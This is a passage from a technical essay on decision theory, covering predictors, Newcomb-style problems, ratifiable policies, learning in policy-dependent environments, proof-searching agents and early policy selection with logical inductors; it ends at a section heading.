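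Kosoy suggests that pseudocausality might serve as a standard of fairness for decision problems. Under this standard, a problem may penalize an agent for what it will do later, or for what it would have done had a coin landed differently, but not for what it would do in a case with probability zero. Kosoy isn't sure that this is the right standard.

A good reason to doubt this standard of fairness is that it counts a bank as unfair if the bank never errs and refuses loans to people who would default, even though the bank is only protecting its money. If the same bank made one mistake in a billion, it would count as fair. The best-response assumption instead allows any reaction that serves the predictor's own goals.

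### What repetition guarantees

A theorem states what pseudocausality is good for. Suppose the agent faces the same problem again and again and gives each episode γ times as much weight as the one before, where γ is slightly below 1. If the problem satisfies pseudocausality, then as γ approaches 1:

- The lowest expected loss that the agent can achieve in the model, with Murphy choosing the forecasts, approaches the lowest it can achieve in the original problem.
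- Policies that come ever closer to the lowest loss in the model also come ever closer to the lowest loss in the original problem.

Half of the proof is short. Murphy can always predict correctly, so a policy never looks better in the model than it really is.

For the other half, suppose the agent follows π* in every episode, and let L* be its expected loss per episode when the forecasts are right. Murphy can raise the loss above L* in an episode only by making a forecast that the agent might contradict. If no contradiction were possible, every outcome under the predicted policy would be compatible with π*, so by pseudocausality the predicted policy would also be optimal and the loss would be at most L*. Murphy has only finitely many relevant ways to play an episode, so there is some a < 1 such that each attempt to raise the loss leaves at most a fraction a of the probability.

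After m attempts, at most aᵐ of the probability is left, and the agent's total loss can't exceed that. If Murphy makes many attempts, almost no probability is left, so the total loss is small. If Murphy makes only a few, they affect only a few episodes, which hardly matter when γ is close to 1. Murphy can't keep the total much above L* in either case.

According to Kosoy, an agent converges to the payoff that UDT promises if its prior already contains the right hypothesis about the predictor. The theorem doesn't show that an agent will discover that hypothesis unaided.

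### How a small error rate helps

Suppose that when the predictor in the transparent problem predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the second one full, it mistakenly fills that box with probability ε. The second box is then full with positive probability under every policy, so the problem satisfies pseudocausality.

On a scale where $1,001,000 is a loss of 0 and getting nothing is a loss of 1, getting $1,000,000 is a loss of about 0.001 and getting $1,000 is a loss of about 0.999. Suppose Murphy predicts that the agent would always take both boxes. We can compare two agents, both of which take both boxes if the second is empty:

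- One also takes both if the second is full. It never contradicts the forecast. It loses 0.999 with probability 1 − ε and nothing with probability ε, so its expected loss is 0.999 × (1 − ε).
- The other takes only the second box if it is full. It loses 0.999 with probability 1 − ε and contradicts the forecast with probability ε, so its expected loss is also 0.999 × (1 − ε).

A single episode doesn't separate them. Over n episodes, the first agent's average loss stays at 0.999 × (1 − ε). If Murphy makes the same forecast every time, the second agent avoids a contradiction only if the box is empty in all n episodes, so its average loss is

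0.999 × (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1%, that is 0.989 for one episode, 0.366 for 100 and about 0.00004 for 1,000.

Murphy can cause a larger average loss by making the false forecast only some of the time. Over 1,000 episodes, Murphy does the most damage by making it about 100 times, which leaves 37% of the probability and an average loss of about 0.037. Over 10,000 episodes, the worst average loss is about 0.004. By 100,000 episodes, Murphy can do no more damage than by predicting correctly every time, and the agent's loss is 0.001, which corresponds to receiving $1,000,000. The agent that always takes both boxes still has a loss of 0.989, so taking only the full box is the better policy.

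The number of episodes required grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. A predictor that errs one time in a million requires about 10,000 times as many episodes as one that errs one time in a hundred. With a perfect predictor, (1 − ε)ⁿ equals 1 for every n, and the two agents never separate. UDT1.1 needs neither errors nor repetition to recommend leaving the $1,000 behind, but it has to start with a correct description of how the predictor reacts to each policy.

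If the predictor makes no errors, the agent can add some randomness itself, such as a biased coin that occasionally reverses its intended action. The predictor forecasts the agent's intention, then fills the box or leaves it empty according to what the agent will actually do after the coin flip. If Murphy falsely predicts that the agent intends to take both boxes on seeing a full one, the coin will sometimes reverse that intention, and the predictor will then fill the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one, which contradicts the forecast. Kosoy notes that learning algorithms often need some random exploration anyway, but finds this solution "a little hacky", and the agent loses a small amount whenever the coin reverses its choice.

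Kosoy and Appel's other repair treats a full box as possible but infinitely unlikely. Murphy must then avoid any forecast that the agent could contradict, even with infinitesimal probability. This works without requiring errors or exploration, but Kosoy says it makes the mathematics much more complicated.

A hypothesis can also specify directly what follows from each policy, without having to be a set of ordinary environments. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* includes a theorem that an agent with a single hypothesis of this kind chooses exactly as UDT would, provided that changes to the agent's policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. A predictor that fills the box today only if the agent will one-box in every later episode, forever, violates this condition. The post calls the result "cheating, in a sense", because the agent starts with the correct hypothesis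 and doesn't have to learn it.

### A first implementation

Most work on infra-Bayesianism has been theoretical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Ahamed, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working agent. Its beliefs are a finite set of evaluators, each of which multiplies a policy's expected reward by a scale factor and adds a constant. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent adds that branch's value to the constant, so it continues to take the branch into account. The agent scores each policy on a list of candidates by its lowest evaluation, then draws an action from the policy with the highest score.

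In Ahamed and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Always one-boxing earns $10α on average and always two-boxing earns $(11 − 10α), so one-boxing is better if α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the optimal policy at every accuracy level tested.

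This checks the program's arithmetic more than it tests learning. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and Ahamed and colleagues state that there is nothing to learn in this setting. The agent compared policies by their expected reward given the predictor's known reaction, as UDT1.1 does. Ahamed and colleagues didn't run causal or evidential agents on the problem and only discuss what such agents would do.

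The experiments without predictors did include Bayesian agents. In two-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly picks one of two options with unknown chances of reward, the infra-Bayesian agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one if it had the same prior and left no probabilities unspecified. In another experiment, the option that gave rewards more often could also be a trap that occasionally took away 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world containing a trap, while the infra-Bayesian agent left this probability unspecified and planned for the worse case.

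When 99% of worlds contained a trap, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent that had a correct prior and always took the option it rated best each suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A similar Bayesian agent that put the chance of a trap at 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. When only 1% of worlds contained a trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it perform worse. Its median regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy, was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with a correct prior.

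The program handles only finite sets of outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and stateless problems, in which the agent's situation doesn't change from one choice to the next. It can't handle the transparent Newcomb problem, because the agent observes the box before it acts. Ahamed and colleagues have begun to extend the program to decisions with several steps. It would need this extension to show whether an agent can learn the right response to a history it never sees.

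## Randomised policies, small changes and learning

A biased coin can help an agent expose a predictor's false forecasts. It can also directly increase the agent's payoff, as it did in the game with Top and Bottom and in Weatherson's game, provided the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not how the coin will land.

### Randomising in Newcomb's problem

The game with Top and Bottom was a small version of Newcomb's problem, and the same trick works with the usual prizes. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. A predictor whose only reward is for guessing correctly fills the opaque box whenever p is above ½, so the agent's ex ante value is:

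- if p > ½: V(p) = 1,000,000 + 1,000 × (1 − p)
- if p < ½: V(p) = 1,000 × (1 − p)

The online post *Cheating Omega* proposes tossing two quantum coins and taking both boxes only if both land tails. Then p is ¾ and the agent expects $1,000,250. As p falls towards ½, the value rises towards $1,000,500. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for the agent to gain from this. If the predictor reverses 1% of its guesses at random, the agent expects $990,250 from tossing two coins, which is still $250 more than from one-boxing.

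A reader of the post objected that this predictor is wrong about the two-coin agent a quarter of the time, while the predictor in the original story is almost never wrong about anyone. If we require near-perfect accuracy against every policy, we are assuming that the predictor also foresees the coin flips. Mixing then doesn't help the agent, and it should always one-box.

Nozick had already blocked the trick in a note to the original paper by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty if it predicts that the agent will consciously randomise. Any mixture is then worth less than $1,000. Another reader of *Cheating Omega* suggested leaving the box empty unless the agent is certain to one-box. Since the agent might die before choosing, one-boxing is never certain, so the reader lowered the requirement to a probability above 99.95%. An agent that one-boxes with a probability just above that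 threshold could still expect to make almost 50 cents more than one that always one-boxes.

These rules suit a fixed-rule predictor. A predictor that best-responds and aims only for accuracy has no reason to follow them, because it would be wrong more often if it guessed "two-boxing" against an agent that one-boxes three times in four. Following them would not discourage randomising either, because the agent's policy is already settled when the predictor responds.

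Bell and colleagues think it is realistic for a predictor to know an AI system's probabilities but not the draw, because the system can act at least pseudo-randomly even when someone who has read its source code knows the distribution it draws from. *Cheating Omega* instead requires physical randomness, because a sufficiently advanced predictor could reproduce a pseudo-random sequence.

Bell and colleagues also note that extracting exact probabilities from code may be infeasible, though a predictor can always estimate them by sampling. Sampling makes the trick less profitable. If the predictor runs the agent once and predicts the same choice, the agent should always one-box. If it runs the agent three times and predicts the majority choice, the best policy is to two-box about one time in 6,000, which gains about 8 cents. With 101 runs, the agent should one-box about 70% of the time and gains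 about $287. The agent gains nearly the full $500 only when the predictor knows the exact probabilities.

### The Surprise Game

In the Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting earns 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, the same probability with which the agent fights. This would happen if, for example, the monster ran the agent's program once and prepared if the simulated agent fought. The ex ante value is

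V(p) = 0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

Its slope, 0.5 − 2p, is zero at p = ¼, so the best policy is to fight a quarter of the time. It earns 9/16, or 0.5625.

An agent following this policy will be tempted to fight more, because the monster is unprepared three times in four, so a fight looks worth 0.75 and playing safe only 0.5. A policy is *ratifiable* if all its actions are optimal when the predictor's response to that policy is held fixed. The only ratifiable policy here is to fight half the time, because then fighting and playing safe both look worth 0.5. This policy earns 0.5, the same as never fighting.

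We can write the slope as (0.5 − p) − p. The bracketed term is the gain from fighting slightly more often if the monster's readiness stayed the same. The final p is the loss from making the monster readier for every fight. Ratifiability requires the bracketed term to be zero but leaves out that loss.

Now suppose that the monster best-responds. Preparing costs it c, which lies between 0 and 1, and an attack costs it 1 if it is unprepared and nothing if it is prepared. It therefore prepares only if p is above c:

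- if p ≤ c: V(p) = 0.5 + 0.5p
- if p > c: V(p) = 0.5 − 0.5p

The best policy is to fight with probability exactly c, which earns 0.5 + 0.5c if the monster breaks the tie in the agent's favour. If the agent fights any more often than that, its value drops by c. With c = ¼, the three kinds of monster compare like this:

| Monster | Best probability of fighting | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees the agent's draw and prepares for every fight | 0 | 0.5 |
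| Prepares with probability p | ¼ | 0.5625 |
| Prepares only if p is above ¼ | ¼ | 0.625 |

The agent has no ratifiable policy against the best-responding monster. When p is at most c, the monster is unprepared, so always fighting looks better. When p is above c, the monster is prepared, so never fighting looks better. A ratifiable policy would exist only if the monster instead broke the tie at p = c by preparing half the time, and the agent would then get 0.5.

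### How far one decision reaches

UDT1.1's search through whole policies becomes more manageable if the effect of an action after one history doesn't depend on what the agent would do after the others. In a *locally affine* environment, raising the probability of an action by a given amount always shifts the probability of an observation by the same amount, whatever the rest of the policy says. ("Affine" means linear plus a constant.)

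Take two actions and two observations, both labelled 0 and 1, and let π(h′) be the probability of action 1 after history h′. The probability that the next observation after history h is a 1 is then

k(h) + Σ m(h, h′) × π(h′),

where the sum covers every history h′. The constant k(h) is the probability of a 1 if the agent always picks action 0. If m(h, h′) is 0.03, switching from action 0 to action 1 after h′ makes a 1 after h more likely by 3 percentage points. The *influence measure* of h consists of these numbers without their signs, so it shows which decisions matter to what happens after h. In counterfactual mugging, the decision after tails has an influence of 1 on whether the agent gets the prize after heads.

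With five steps, local affineness cuts the description of an environment from about 67 billion numbers to 992, because each of the 31 histories needs only one constant and 31 influences. With ten steps, the description takes about a million numbers. Its size grows exponentially with the number of steps rather than double-exponentially.

Many other environments have a locally affine approximation. If the probabilities vary smoothly with the policy, we can pick a default policy and approximate the probabilities near it with an affine function, as a tangent approximates a curve. Far from the default, the approximation may give "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

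If the formula gives valid probabilities for every policy, the influences on any one observation can add up to at most 1. If they added up to more, the policy that takes action 1 wherever the influence is positive and action 0 wherever it is negative would give a probability more than 1 higher than the opposite policy. The affine approximation to a "do exactly as I say" environment exceeds this limit near the policy the environment requires. Switching the action after any one of the 31 histories turns certain reward into certain punishment, so the influences add up to 31.

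### Do early commitments bind forever?

One foolish starting belief might control an updateless agent's behaviour permanently. Suppose the agent gives some weight to a "do exactly as I say" environment. Evidence against that environment doesn't stop the agent from obeying, because the agent may think it is in an unlikely branch from which its choice still affects the start. With influence measures, we can tell when this will happen.

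Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and let μ(h′) be the probability of reaching history h′ under some baseline policy. The agent's action after h′ can change expected utility by at most μ(h′) through what happens next, and by at most the action's influence on the first observation through that observation. Comparing these bounds gives a rough test of whether the agent will choose the action mainly for its effect on what happens next or for its effect on the first observation.

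For example, a history of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million. If the agent's action after that history has an influence of one in a thousand on the first observation, that influence can matter about a thousand times as much as the action's effect on everything that follows. If the influence is only one in a billion, the effect on what follows matters about a thousand times as much as the influence on the first observation.

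When the total influence on the first observation is at most 1, the agent should expect to face at most one history at which that influence is as large as the history's own probability. The expected number of such histories is the sum of their probabilities, which can't exceed the sum of their influences. So the agent mostly stops following commitments meant to influence the first observation. But this bound is an average over the agent's baseline beliefs, and after a history it considered very improbable, it might keep deferring to its first plan forever. A stricter requirement is that the average ratio of influence to probability tends to zero along every history.

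The test as stated covers only the first observation. Each later observation has its own influence measure, which matters in proportion to how likely the agent is to reach that observation.

### Why small improvements miss a jump

The ex ante value may not be locally affine in the policy, even when the probabilities of observations are. In the original Surprise Game, the probability of a fight and the probability of winning it are each linear in p, but V depends on their product. An agent therefore needs to know its current policy to judge whether a change would help.

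The agent could still find the best policy by small steps. If it starts by never fighting, the slope is 0.5, so it gradually raises its probability of fighting until the slope reaches zero at p = ¼. An agent that can't randomise can do something similar by fighting whenever it thinks its probability of fighting is below ¼ and playing safe whenever it thinks it is above. If its beliefs about itself are accurate, they will stay close to ¼, and it will fight about a quarter of the time.

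With a best-responding monster, the influence of p on the monster's preparation is zero everywhere except at c, where the response jumps and its slope is undefined. Below c, the agent calculates that fighting more is better, and nothing in its calculation indicates the drop at c. Above c, it calculates that fighting less is better and turns back. If it keeps taking steps of the same small size, it spends about half its time just below c and half just above. Its average payoff is then about 0.5, no more than it would get by playing safe.

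Small improvements lead to a worse result in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that guesses the likelier act. The slope of V is −1,000 on both sides of ½, so every small improvement means one-boxing slightly less often. An agent that starts as a reliable one-boxer gains a few dollars at a time until its probability of one-boxing falls below ½ and it loses the million. It then continues to always two-boxing, which earns $1,000, and the gradient there still favours two-boxing. Against a predictor that samples the agent's policy once, one-boxing more often always raises the value, so the same procedure leads to one-boxing.

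### Learners that assign values to actions

Learning algorithms often improve by small steps, and many also treat the environment's response as fixed. In *value-based reinforcement learning*, the learner estimates the future reward from each action in each state. It updates these estimates from experience and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate, while occasionally trying the others.

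Bell and colleagues prove that any policy such a learner settles on must be ratifiable, provided that the learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always picks an action it rates highest. If some other action were better, given the environment's response to the current policy, the learner would eventually rate that action higher and change its policy.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. Always one-boxing earns 10, and always two-boxing earns 5. But under any given policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, because occasionally trying the other action doesn't change the predictor's response. The learner can therefore settle only on two-boxing.

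If the learner stops experimenting, only the actions it still uses have to be equally good. Every deterministic policy satisfies this weaker condition, so a learner that stops two-boxing early enough can remain a one-boxer. Even the weaker condition excludes some optimal policies. Bell and colleagues give an example in which mixing two actions almost evenly earns the highest reward, but one of the actions always earns exactly 1 more than the other. A learner that uses both will drift towards the better action and away from the optimal mixture.

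The best policy is sometimes ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, a problem due to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, an agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death has gone to the same one. Death knows the agent's policy and, in Bell and colleagues' version, picks each city with the same probability as the agent. Mixing evenly is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Best and ratifiable policies also coincide in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, if the opponent best-responds to the agent's policy. Any ratifiable policy then gives the agent the best result it can guarantee. They conflict in Newcomb's problem and the Surprise Game because the agent can gain by changing the predictor's response, and a learner that compares actions doesn't count that gain.

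In a continuous environment, a ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may never reach it. An *ε-greedy* learner picks its top-rated action except when it occasionally experiments at random, so it can't mix evenly in Death in Damascus and never settles. A *softmax* learner, which gives higher-rated actions higher probabilities and becomes more selective over time, can do better. Bell and colleagues simulated a variant in which the best policy is to choose one city two thirds of the time, and found that a softmax learner reliably learned this policy if it became selective slowly enough.

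They also construct a three-action problem, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. Learning pushes the softmax agent away from that mixture when it is nearby, and they prove that the agent almost surely never converges.

A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's probabilities, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock leads to a draw every time and earns 0, the most any policy can earn. But paper then looks worth 1, so the learner switches to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. The only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, which averages −3, the lowest of any policy. In simulations, the learners kept cycling, and the ε-greedy ones took longer over each cycle as time went on. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner converges to a policy here, but they have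 no proof for the softmax learner.

### Retraining against a changing world

Research on *performative reinforcement learning* studies environments that change when someone deploys a policy in them. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces, which is essentially ratifiability. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier work aimed for stable policies even though they are suboptimal, and it looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal policy instead.

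The usual method is repeated retraining, in which the learner finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, lets the environment react and starts again. In the original Surprise Game, retraining against an unprepared monster produces an agent that always fights. The monster then always prepares, so the next agent never fights, and the cycle repeats. Once the monster has reacted, always fighting earns 0 and never fighting earns 0.5, an average of 0.25.

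Smoothing each round of retraining can prevent such cycles if the environment reacts weakly enough to changes in policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the assumptions needed for this as strong, and studies mixtures of policies as a way to avoid them. Any method that requires weak reactions will have difficulty with a best-responding predictor, because a tiny change in policy can completely change the predictor's response. Even a method that reached a stable policy in the Surprise Game would earn only 0.5.

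### Why no learner succeeds everywhere

A learner can avoid the bias towards ratifiable policies by assigning values to whole policies. The infra-Bayesian program of Ahamed and colleagues does this and finds the best mixture in Death in Damascus, but it is given a full description of the rewards from the start. An agent without such a description has to learn how the world reacts to each policy, and no method of learning this works in every policy-dependent environment.

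There is one "do exactly as I say" environment for each policy. If the only feedback is whether the agent's policy was the right one, a failed attempt rules out just that policy. In the five-step case, which has 2.1 billion deterministic policies, finding the right one takes more than a billion attempts on average. A prior that makes some policies more likely than others speeds up the search in some of these environments and slows it down in others.

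A predictor might not allow repeated attempts. One partner might cooperate forever if and only if the agent's first move is A, and another if and only if it is B. The agent could secure cooperation from either if it knew which one it faced, but it can't learn this before its first move, and it can't change that move afterwards. Experimenting is also part of a policy, so a predictor can respond to it. If a predictor fills a box only for agents that would never try two-boxing, a learner that would try it to compare the results will find the box empty.

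Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if each partner is sure to cooperate with at least one fixed strategy. They suggest assuming that partners adapt rationally.

The standard measure of success, external regret, compares a player's results with those of the best single action against the moves its opponents actually made, so it ignores how the opponents would have reacted. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) discusses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players who copy each other's previous move, starting with cooperation, average 0.6 each, while two who always defect get 0.2. The cooperators still have external regret,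 because each could have gained by defecting if the other had kept cooperating.

Liu and colleagues propose a measure that includes the opponents' reactions. The cooperators do well under this measure, but in the worst case a learner's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The learner can do better only if memory is restricted so that players who see similar histories behave similarly. This excludes partners who never forgive a wrong first move.

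### Learning against best-responding opponents

A learner can exploit the best-response assumption, because each response is optimal against a connected block of policies with flat boundaries. In the Surprise Game with a best-responding monster, the agent can find the boundary by binary search. It sets p to ½ and sees whether the monster prepares. If so, c is below ½ and the agent tries ¼; if not, it tries ¾. After ten rounds it knows c to within 1/1,024. It can then set p to the lower end of that range and lose at most about 0.0005 compared with the best policy. Binary search works here where small steps failed because it uses the jump at the boundary, whereas the agent taking small steps looked only at slopes.

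*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to games with more actions. The leader knows nothing about the follower's payoffs and only sees how it responds to each commitment. The algorithm finds the boundaries between responses, then calculates the best commitment within each block. It doesn't need to control how the follower breaks ties, because it tests policies just inside a block instead of on its edge. The number of rounds stays manageable if one side has few actions. Otherwise it can grow exponentially, and an earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

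Learning is harder if the agent meets different kinds of predictor. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader that knows what each type of follower wants but not how common the types are. The leader's total loss compared with always using the best commitment grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This holds even if the leader sees only the followers' actions, though the bounds are then much larger.

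If the leader doesn't know the types' payoffs either, seeing their actions isn't enough. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) construct games in which only a tiny block of commitments earns the leader anything, and every commitment outside it produces the same feedback. The leader has to search for the block with almost no guidance, as in a "do exactly as I say" environment. With payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, the loss can be of the order of 2⁶⁴. The best-response assumption therefore doesn't make every environment learnable. But if the leader learns each follower's type after the round, its loss again grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

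An opponent can behave like a best-responding predictor without reading the agent's policy. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a leader can steer any opponent with vanishing external regret to the leader-follower outcome by repeating the same policy until the opponent has learned to best-respond. The leader can sometimes get more than the leader-follower payoff against such opponents, unless they satisfy the stronger condition of vanishing swap regret. However, *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites results showing that finding the right policy can take exponentially many rounds against certain learners that are slow to forget, and can be impossible if the opponent is noisy or acts strategically.

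Personnat and colleagues assume that followers care only about the current round, which rules out bluffing. Suppose the monster's true threshold is ¼, but it prepares whenever p is above 0.1. The agent's binary search then leads it to fight only 10% of the time. The agent earns 0.55 per round instead of 0.625, and the monster loses 0.1 instead of 0.25. Bluffing lowers the monster's payoff while the agent is still searching, but raises its total payoff over enough rounds. The agent can't distinguish the bluff from a real threshold of 0.1 by the monster's behaviour alone.

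## Predictors that are weaker than the agent

The best-responding monster in the Surprise Game knows exactly how likely the agent is to fight. A predictor with less computing power than the agent may have to estimate this probability and best-respond to the estimate. In the formula for ex ante value, the response r(π, s) then becomes r(π̂, s), where π̂ is the predictor's estimate of the agent's policy. The actual policy π affects the response only through π̂.

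An inaccurate estimate can still depend on the policy. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), for example, one-boxing remains the better policy against a predictor that is right only 75% of the time.

To separate accuracy from dependence on the agent's policy, suppose the predictor works out that policy with probability w and otherwise guesses as it would about anyone. The fallback guess adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so one-boxing is better if w × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, or w is above 0.1%. The 75% predictor could work out the policy half the time and otherwise toss a coin. A predictor that guesses "two-boxing" about everyone has w = 0. Its record would be perfect if it made predictions only about two-boxers, but the agent should still take both boxes because the agent's policy doesn't affect the guess.

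### Agent simulates predictor

In April 2010 Gary Drescher posed a problem in which the agent's own computing power seems to reduce w to zero. Drescher credited Dai and others with similar scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it has a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and knows how much computing power the agent has. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor completely. The problem, called *agent simulates predictor*, then unfolds like this:

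1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast now has probability 1 whichever action the agent considers, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better than one-boxing.
3. The predictor knows that the agent reasons this way, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Its simulation had correctly shown a predictor making a correct forecast.

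A UDT agent too slow to run the simulation could have treated the forecast as dependent on its choice, one-boxed and received the million. The agent that writes 1 in the demand game is also worse off because it can run such a simulation.

The forecast depends on how the agent makes decisions, and an agent that calculates the forecast and then treats it as settled is deciding in the way the predictor foresaw. The forecast can therefore depend on the agent when the predictor makes it and be fixed when the agent reasons about it, although some readers objected that this makes the problem contradictory.

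Another objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a fair problem may respond to an agent's policy but not to the procedure that selected it. The best-response model meets this condition because it treats any two agents with the same policy the same way. A weaker predictor may fill the box for an agent that one-boxes for a simple reason but leave it empty for one that one-boxes after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, so agents with the same policy can get different payoffs. V(π) is therefore undefined unless the problem specifies how the agent arrives at π, and UDT1.1 has no way to compare methods of arriving at a policy.

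### Axioms and computing power

Slepnev devised a formal model of the problem using agents that search for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein describe such an agent in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it considers every action and looks for a proof that the action would lead to that outcome. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

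In logic, a false assumption implies anything, so if an agent using this method could prove that it won't one-box, it could also prove that one-boxing would earn it a billion dollars. Soares and Fallenstein explain that an agent using the method on its own decision is safe from this problem as long as its axioms are consistent. A proof that it won't take some action would yield a proof that the action leads to the best outcome on its list. The agent would then take the action, contradicting the proof that it wouldn't, unless it had already found another action that leads to the best outcome. They warn that the axioms may be too weak for the agent to find the right proofs if other agents are searching for proofs about it.

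Two versions of Newcomb's problem show when that happens. They use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the much stronger standard axioms for set theory. ZFC can prove that everything PA proves is true, while PA can't even prove that ZFC is consistent. In both, the predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will one-box.

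| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | All PA proofs |
| Predictor searches | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a length limit |
| More computing power | Predictor | Agent |
| Stronger axioms | Agent | Predictor |
| Agent's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the agent has the stronger axioms, it can prove that the forecast will be right. The agent's search is finite, so a proof in PA can follow every step and establish what the agent does. The agent also knows that PA proves only truths. These two facts give it a short proof that it one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes. One-boxing therefore leads to a full box and $1,000,000. The agent finds no proof that either action leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box. The predictor retraces this reasoning and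 fills the box.

Suppose the agent has more computing power than the predictor but weaker axioms. It can then retrace the predictor's search and see the forecast, but it can't prove the forecast is right. If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and it takes both. If the forecast is two-boxing, it proves that taking both leads to $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. The predictor can prove all this within its length limit, so it leaves the box empty.

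Two-boxing is arguably correct here, because the agent has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But the agent also ends up with a proof that one-boxing would earn it nothing and no proof that it would earn $1,000,000, although an agent that predictably one-boxed would have received the million. Giving the agent and the predictor each an axiom that the other's axioms are consistent wouldn't make the contest fair, because both sets of axioms would then be inconsistent.

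### Deciding early

Nesov suggested that the agent might decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what the agent will do. In a related problem that makes this idea precise, the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps and assumes two-boxing if the program hasn't finished by then. The agent has to choose how long to think as well as how many boxes to take.

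The predictor gives up after N steps. An agent that can prove facts about its own running time will one-box in time if N is huge but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents. It fails if N is a random number with no short definition, because any proof about the problem must then include N, which takes about log N bits. Trying every proof of that length takes about N steps or more, so the predictor gives up before the agent finds the proof.

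A general rule for stopping early is hard to state for agents that search for proofs. The agent has to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does, but late enough to have established that the predictor's proofs are reliable. Probably no stopping point meets both conditions. An agent that reasons with probabilities has a better chance, because it can become confident in a predictor's axioms without proving them consistent.

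*Logical Induction* (2016) introduced a method of assigning such probabilities to mathematical claims. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices in a market where a share in a claim, say that the millionth digit of pi is even, pays $1 if the claim is true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a *logical inductor* as a computable reasoning process whose prices no polynomial-time trading strategy can exploit. A program can implement one by combining more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and setting prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain by trading. The prices improve as the program runs.

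*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski 2017) proposes using two stages of the same inductor. An agent that can run the inductor for n stages first runs it for a much smaller number, f(n). It uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy, which here means a program that takes the inductor's final state as input and returns an action. Then it runs the inductor to stage n and does what the policy prescribes. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent with a million stages available chooses its policy after about 20.

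Suppose the predictor runs an inductor for g(n) stages, where g(n) is less than n but much larger than f(n). The agent can eventually calculate the forecast, but it doesn't know it when choosing its policy. The predictor has time to follow that choice and respond to it. The early probabilities therefore link the policy of one-boxing with a full box, and the agent adopts that policy. If the predictor only needs to be 95% confident of one-boxing to fill the box, the agent can again randomise and stay just above the threshold. If the money in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence, the agent should always one-box.

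The same method handles a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The agent commits to paying as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). The agent also refuses to pay the XOR blackmailer.

Demski adds a case in which the predictor is the agent's creator. The creator wants an agent that plants flowers, has given it an arbitrary utility function, and will run it only if inspecting its code shows that it will plant them. Planting lowers the agent's utility, but never existing would lower it more. The agent will plant flowers if it selects its policy before it has deduced that it exists. The method may fail if the agent's axioms include its existence from the start.

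### What early policy selection lacks

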